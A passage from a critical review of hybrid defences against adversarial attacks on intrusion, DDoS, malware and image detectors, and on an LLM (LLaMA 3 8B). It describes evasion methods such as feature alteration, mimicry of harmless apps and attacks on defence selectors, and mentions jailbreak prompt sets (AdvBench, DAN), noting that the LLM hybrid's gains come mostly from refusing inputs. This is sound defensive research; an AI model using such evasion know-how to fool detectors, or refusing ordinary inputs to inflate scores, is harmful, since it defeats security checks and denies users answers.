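*A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks* (Roshan, 2026) combines adversarial training with Gaussian data augmentation, which adds random noise to the training data. This defence raised the detector's accuracy from 26.49% to 96.57% under FGSM and from 49.61% to 89.20% under a Carlini-Wagner attack.

The noise settings in these tests ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0009. If the features were scaled from 0 to 1, as is common, the largest setting would be about 35 times smaller than the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255. A sender can easily make much larger changes by padding a flow. The Carlini-Wagner attack also seems to have been weak, since the undefended detector was still correct about half the time. On images, the attack succeeded against every undefended network Carlini and Wagner tried. Roshan describes the danger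 as harmless traffic being labelled malicious, but most intruders want their malicious traffic to pass as harmless.

*A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the core model. It concerns distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic. A generative network produced attack flows with five randomly chosen features altered, and three detectors trained on these along with the original data. The tests used flows with five or nine altered features:

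| Detector | Attacks caught, five features altered | Attacks caught, nine features altered |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 96.89% |
| TF | 99.94% | 80.02% |
| DNE | 58.48% | 16.31% |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, handled the harder attack well, but DNE missed most of it. The study's other scores imply that none of the detectors, even the weakest, raised a false alarm. This would happen if the test sets contained only attacks, so the results probably don't measure false alarms. Altering features at random may also create impossible flows. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) makes a similar objection to an earlier defence, whose developers trained a random forest on generated flows without checking that those flows could be real traffic.

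*GADoT* (2022) tests its DDoS detector on altered versions of realistic network traces. It also keeps the generator separate from the detector during training, to avoid the weak training attacks that Tramèr and colleagues found in several image defences.

*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) protects a detector that represents traffic as a graph, with machines as points and flows as the links between them. During training, the method reroutes harmless flows to machines with very few connections, which creates new links. It adds these altered flows gradually and keeps the changes within realistic limits. Larger changes did not help the defender and could reduce accuracy on ordinary traffic.

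Some hybrids change so much at once that the source of any gain is unclear. *A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) combines adversarial training, rebalanced datasets, new features, an ensemble and extensive tuning. It reports an average 35% increase in detection accuracy and a 12.5% reduction in false positives on the standard datasets NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. Rebalancing or tuning could account for some of this improvement without making the detector harder to attack. It is also unclear whether the 35% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. From a baseline of 60%, the first would give 81% and the second 95%.

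### SAGE: choosing a defence for each flow

Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, train a selector to send each flow to whichever of ten defences should handle it best. The ten include TRADES, three other forms of adversarial training, feature squeezing and defensive distillation. The selector learns in three steps:

1. Run attacked flows through all ten defences and label each flow with the one that did best.
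2. Use active learning, which picks the most informative examples, to reduce the amount of training data.
3. Train a set of decision trees to predict the best defence from the flow's features.

The tests used nine attacks on four datasets, three of them from industrial or household devices connected to the internet. The scores are macro-F1, which combines missed items and false alarms for each class of traffic, then averages over the classes so that rare ones count equally. "Best single" is the defence that did best on average in the selector's training data:

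| Dataset | No defence, unattacked | SAGE, unattacked | No defence, attacked | Best single, attacked | SAGE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 90.70 | 94.79 | 35.79 | 76.23 | 85.03 |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 94.24 | 98.84 | 30.19 | 59.49 | 61.43 |
| X-IIoTID | 98.40 | 98.17 | 18.01 | 80.25 | 84.85 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 94.41 | 97.80 | 70.56 | 79.65 | 82.61 |

Under attack, SAGE scored 1.9 to 8.8 points higher than the best single defence, and it also did better on unattacked traffic. This gain is useful but much smaller than the 201% in the paper's abstract. The 201% is the average of the relative gains over nine attacks on WUSTL-IIoT alone, where the average score rose by only 1.94 points. Most of it comes from DeepFool, where the score rose from 2.13 to 40.47, a gain of 1,800%. SAGE did worse than the best single defence on five of the other eight attacks.

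CaFA, the most realistic of the nine attacks, tries to keep altered features consistent with one another. Against it, SAGE scored 95.28 on UNSW-NB15, about 71 on X-IIoTID and Edge-IIoTset, and only 32.23 on WUSTL-IIoT. CaFA alters a flow's features rather than its packets, so even these results don't show how SAGE would handle real altered traffic.

All ten defences were tested on the same sets of attacked flows, so the attacks were not adapted to each defence. Two of the nine attacks, PGD and the basic iterative method, gave identical scores for every system on every dataset, so together they amount to one test. The selector also seems to have been trained on the same underlying flows it was tested on, but attacked at a different strength, which could make its choices look better than they would be on new traffic.

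Chen and colleagues tested the selector on unfamiliar attacks by leaving some out of its training. When they left out DeepFool, the WUSTL-IIoT score against it fell from 36.24 to 0.99. When they left out CaFA, the Edge-IIoTset score against it fell from 70.51 to 31.13, close to the undefended detector's 29.97. The averages fell by at most 5.5 points because most attacks stayed in the training data. Chen and colleagues describe this as global stability, but the score on the omitted attack matters more to someone facing a new attack.

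They report no attack on the selector. An adaptive attacker would look for a change that both sends the flow to a weak defence and fools that defence. This may be easier than beating the best defence, because the attacker can choose among ten defences.

### Random voting and a dual-phase image defence

Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, in *HybridMTD*, train ten different networks, pick four at random for each input and take a vote. There is no adversarial training. They tested the system on images, heart signals, tweets and KDD, an intrusion dataset from 1999. The FGSM results for KDD and tweets are:

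| System | KDD, clean | KDD, FGSM | Tweets, clean | Tweets, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed network | 99.88% | 41.42% | 66.52% | 19.72% |
| One random network | 99.82% | 57.40% | 66.10% | 21.36% |
| Vote of four random networks | 99.82% | 96.43% | 66.10% | 22.18% |

The defence barely helped on tweets. Tahayori and colleagues explain that examples made for some of the networks also fooled most of the others, so few networks voted correctly.

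The KDD figures are hard to reconcile. If a randomly chosen network is right 57.4% of the time, a vote of four networks from the same ten can be right at most about 88% of the time, even if the wrong votes never agree. The reported 96.43% is higher, so the two systems probably faced different adversarial examples. The attacker also targeted only four of the ten networks. Tahayori and colleagues assume the attacker knows every network in the pool, so the natural adaptive test would be an attack on all ten, which they leave to future work.

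*Improving Security-Sensitive Deep Learning Models through Adversarial Training and Hybrid Defense Mechanisms* (Wen, Danso and Danso, 2025) presents a two-phase defence for security uses but tests it only on images. In the first phase, the network trains with TRADES against gradually stronger attacks. In the second, the deployed system detects suspicious inputs, reconstructs or smooths them, and combines the predictions of several models. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports 85.10% accuracy on clean images and 66.50% under attack, compared with 83.00% and 65.41% for PGD-based adversarial training.

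The baseline's 65.41% is much higher than the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for Mądry and colleagues' network. Unless the baseline used far better training, the attack was much weaker than AutoAttack. Wen and colleagues say they used AutoAttack but give no separate figure for it. The gain of 1.09 points is also small, and their 95% confidence interval for the new defence, 65.10% to 67.90%, includes the baseline's score. They don't report results with parts of the defence removed, so the run-time layers may have contributed nothing.

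### A hybrid for language understanding

Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, add three defences to LLaMA 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters:

- **Entropy.** The system refuses an input if the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer are spread too widely.
- **Uncertainty.** Training teaches the model to say whether it is sure of its answer, and the system can refuse when it isn't.
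- **Geometry.** The system removes the strongest shared direction from the model's internal representation of the text, because attacks may exploit it.

A small network then chooses one of the three for each input, using 31 features such as word count, entropy and the model's confidence. The attacks misspell words or replace them with synonyms, such as "glad" for "happy".

The hybrid's accuracy counts only the inputs it answers, while the geometric layer never refuses. The last column therefore gives the hybrid's correct answers as a share of all inputs. The results on unattacked text are:

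| Dataset | Geometric layer alone | Hybrid, answered inputs | Hybrid, refused | Hybrid, correct out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 81.65% | 95.10% | 14.11% | 81.7% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 79.26% | 88.02% | 22.15% | 68.5% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 78.62% | 89.35% | 0.08% | 89.3% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 79.99% | 91.61% | 0.31% | 91.3% |

On FEVER, refusals account for the whole apparent gain of 13 points. On HotpotQA, the hybrid gets fewer questions right than the geometric layer alone. On the other two datasets, it does about 11 points better, if the very low refusal rates there are correct.

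Under attack on FEVER, the hybrid refused 81.11% of inputs and was 89.38% accurate on the rest. It therefore answered only 17% of attacked inputs correctly, compared with 76.25% for the geometric layer. This could still be a good result if refusing an attacked input does no harm. However, the accuracy and refusal rate imply wrong answers on 2% of attacked inputs, which is inconsistent with the reported attack success rate of 13.23%. The attack on HotpotQA was a poor test because the undefended model's accuracy rose under it, from 44.00% to 50.99%.

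The selector also receives a feature that identifies the dataset, and the entropy threshold differs between datasets. A deployed system would not usually have this information. Abouzaid and colleagues leave attacks on the whole pipeline to future work and note that an attacker might exploit the selector as well as the three defences.

The hybrid also refused 97.31% of the prompts in AdvBench and 85.69% of those in DAN, two collections of prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. Both collections contain only attacks, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

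### Malware detectors that limit what additions can do

Image defences don't transfer easily to malware. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences on two malware datasets and found that all of them except adversarial training performed worse than they did on images.

Attackers can easily add harmless code to malware, but removing code may break it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) uses this asymmetry in an architectural defence. Its detector uses only features that an attacker can increase but not decrease, and its classifier is monotonic, meaning that the "malicious" score never falls when a feature increases. An attacker who can only increase these features therefore cannot change a "malicious" classification to "harmless".

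Suppose a detector scores Android apps with

s = 3 · (sends texts) + 2 · (reads contacts) − 4 · (contains a game library)

and flags an app when s is above 3. A malicious app that sends texts and reads contacts scores 5. If its author adds an unused game library, the score falls to 1 and the app passes. A monotonic detector can't have the negative weight, so the score stays at 5. But an honest game that sends texts and reads contacts now also scores 5, and the detector raises a false alarm.

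The choice of features matters as much as the classifier. If 200 of a program's 1,000 instructions are suspicious, adding 1,000 harmless ones cuts the suspicious share from 20% to 10%, but the count stays at 200. Counts are therefore suitable features for a monotonic detector, unlike shares.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, warn that monotonic classifiers tend to lose a lot of detection accuracy, and that they fail if the attacker can both add and remove features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* addresses the loss of accuracy with ERDALT, a framework that learns to transform the features while training a monotonic classifier. The paper proves that any robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one on suitably transformed features. A good monotonic detector therefore exists whenever a good robust one does, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find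 it.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to prove robustness. It adapts randomised smoothing by randomly removing features and adding noise, which requires no change to the classifier's architecture. The method targets metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code without changing what the code does. The proof's practical value depends on whether real rewriting tools alter few enough features to stay within the certified limit.

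### PAD: adversarial training with a detector

PAD, short for Principled Adversarial Malware Detection, combines a malware detector with an adversarial-input detector and trains both against attacks on the pair. It classifies an app as follows:

| Adversarial-input detector | Malware detector | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Harmless | Harmless |
| Not flagged | Malicious | Malicious |
| Flagged | Malicious | Malicious |
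| Flagged | Harmless | Not sure |

An attack succeeds only if the malware detector answers "harmless" and the other detector doesn't flag the app. During training, the attack therefore searches for the change that maximises

malware detector's loss − λ · suspicion score

where λ sets how much avoiding suspicion matters. For most networks this objective has many separate peaks, and a gradient attack may get stuck on a low one. PAD builds the suspicion score from a convex network, whose output curves upwards like a bowl. Subtracting enough of it from a sufficiently smooth loss leaves a single peak, which gradient steps can find. Training can then use stronger attacks.

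The mathematical guarantee covers finding strong attacks during training, not whether the finished detector resists every attack. App features are also discrete, so the attack has to round its result, and the rounded version may not be the strongest attack available.

Li and colleagues tested the full system on two collections of Android apps, Drebin and Malscan, against a range of attacks, 18 of them adaptive. Accuracy was at least 81.18% under each of 30 attacks on Drebin and at least 83.45% under each of 27 attacks on Malscan. It could be lower if an attacker chose the most effective attack for each app. Without attacks, the defence lowered accuracy by less than 2.16%.

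The main weakness was mimicry, in which the attacker makes versions of the malware that resemble different harmless apps and keeps any that evade detection. PAD's accuracy fell below these minimums when the attacker imitated 30 apps on Drebin or 10 on Malscan. Mimicry needs no knowledge of the detector's parameters, only the ability to query it, so limiting queries would be a sensible addition.

Li and colleagues also turned feature changes back into working malware and compared PAD with commercial scanners. PAD did better than Symantec and Comodo, about as well as Microsoft, and worse than Avira and ESET-NOD32. The attacks used knowledge of PAD's features but not of the scanners', which put PAD at a disadvantage.

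### Which claims the tests support

The table compares how the six main hybrids were tested. For Roshan's defence, it covers only what the abstract reports:

| Study | Adaptive attack | Realistic manipulation | Each layer alone | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roshan | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues (SAGE) | No | Partly: one attack with consistent features | Partly: best single defence | Only within macro-F1 |
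| Abouzaid and colleagues | No | Partly: typos and synonyms | Yes | Refusals for the hybrid, but not for its single layers |
| Tahayori and colleagues (HybridMTD) | Partly: four of ten networks | No | Partly: random choice without voting | Not separately |
| Wen and colleagues (dual-phase) | None described | Images only | No | Claimed to be under 5% |
| Li and colleagues (PAD) | Yes: 18 attacks | Yes: working malware | Compared with seven other defences | Small loss of clean accuracy |

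Of the six, only PAD has good evidence of resistance to an attacker who knows about every layer, and that evidence excludes mimicry with many models. PAD's developers produced the evidence, so an independent test could lower the figures.

SAGE's results support the narrower claim that different defences suit different known attacks and that a selector can take advantage of this. Roshan's results support using adversarial training and noise against very small changes of the kinds tested. Abouzaid and colleagues have good evidence that their method gives better answers on unattacked text for two of their four datasets, but not that it is robust to an adaptive attacker. HybridMTD may help when adversarial examples rarely transfer between its networks, but its KDD results need checking first. The dual-phase results don't establish that the added layers improve on adversarial training.

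A more convincing test of intrusion detection would start from the packets. The tester would alter only malicious traffic, send it through a real or simulated network to confirm that the intrusion still works, and recompute every feature from the recorded packets. The tester would then measure the false-alarm rate on unaltered harmless traffic at the same threshold.
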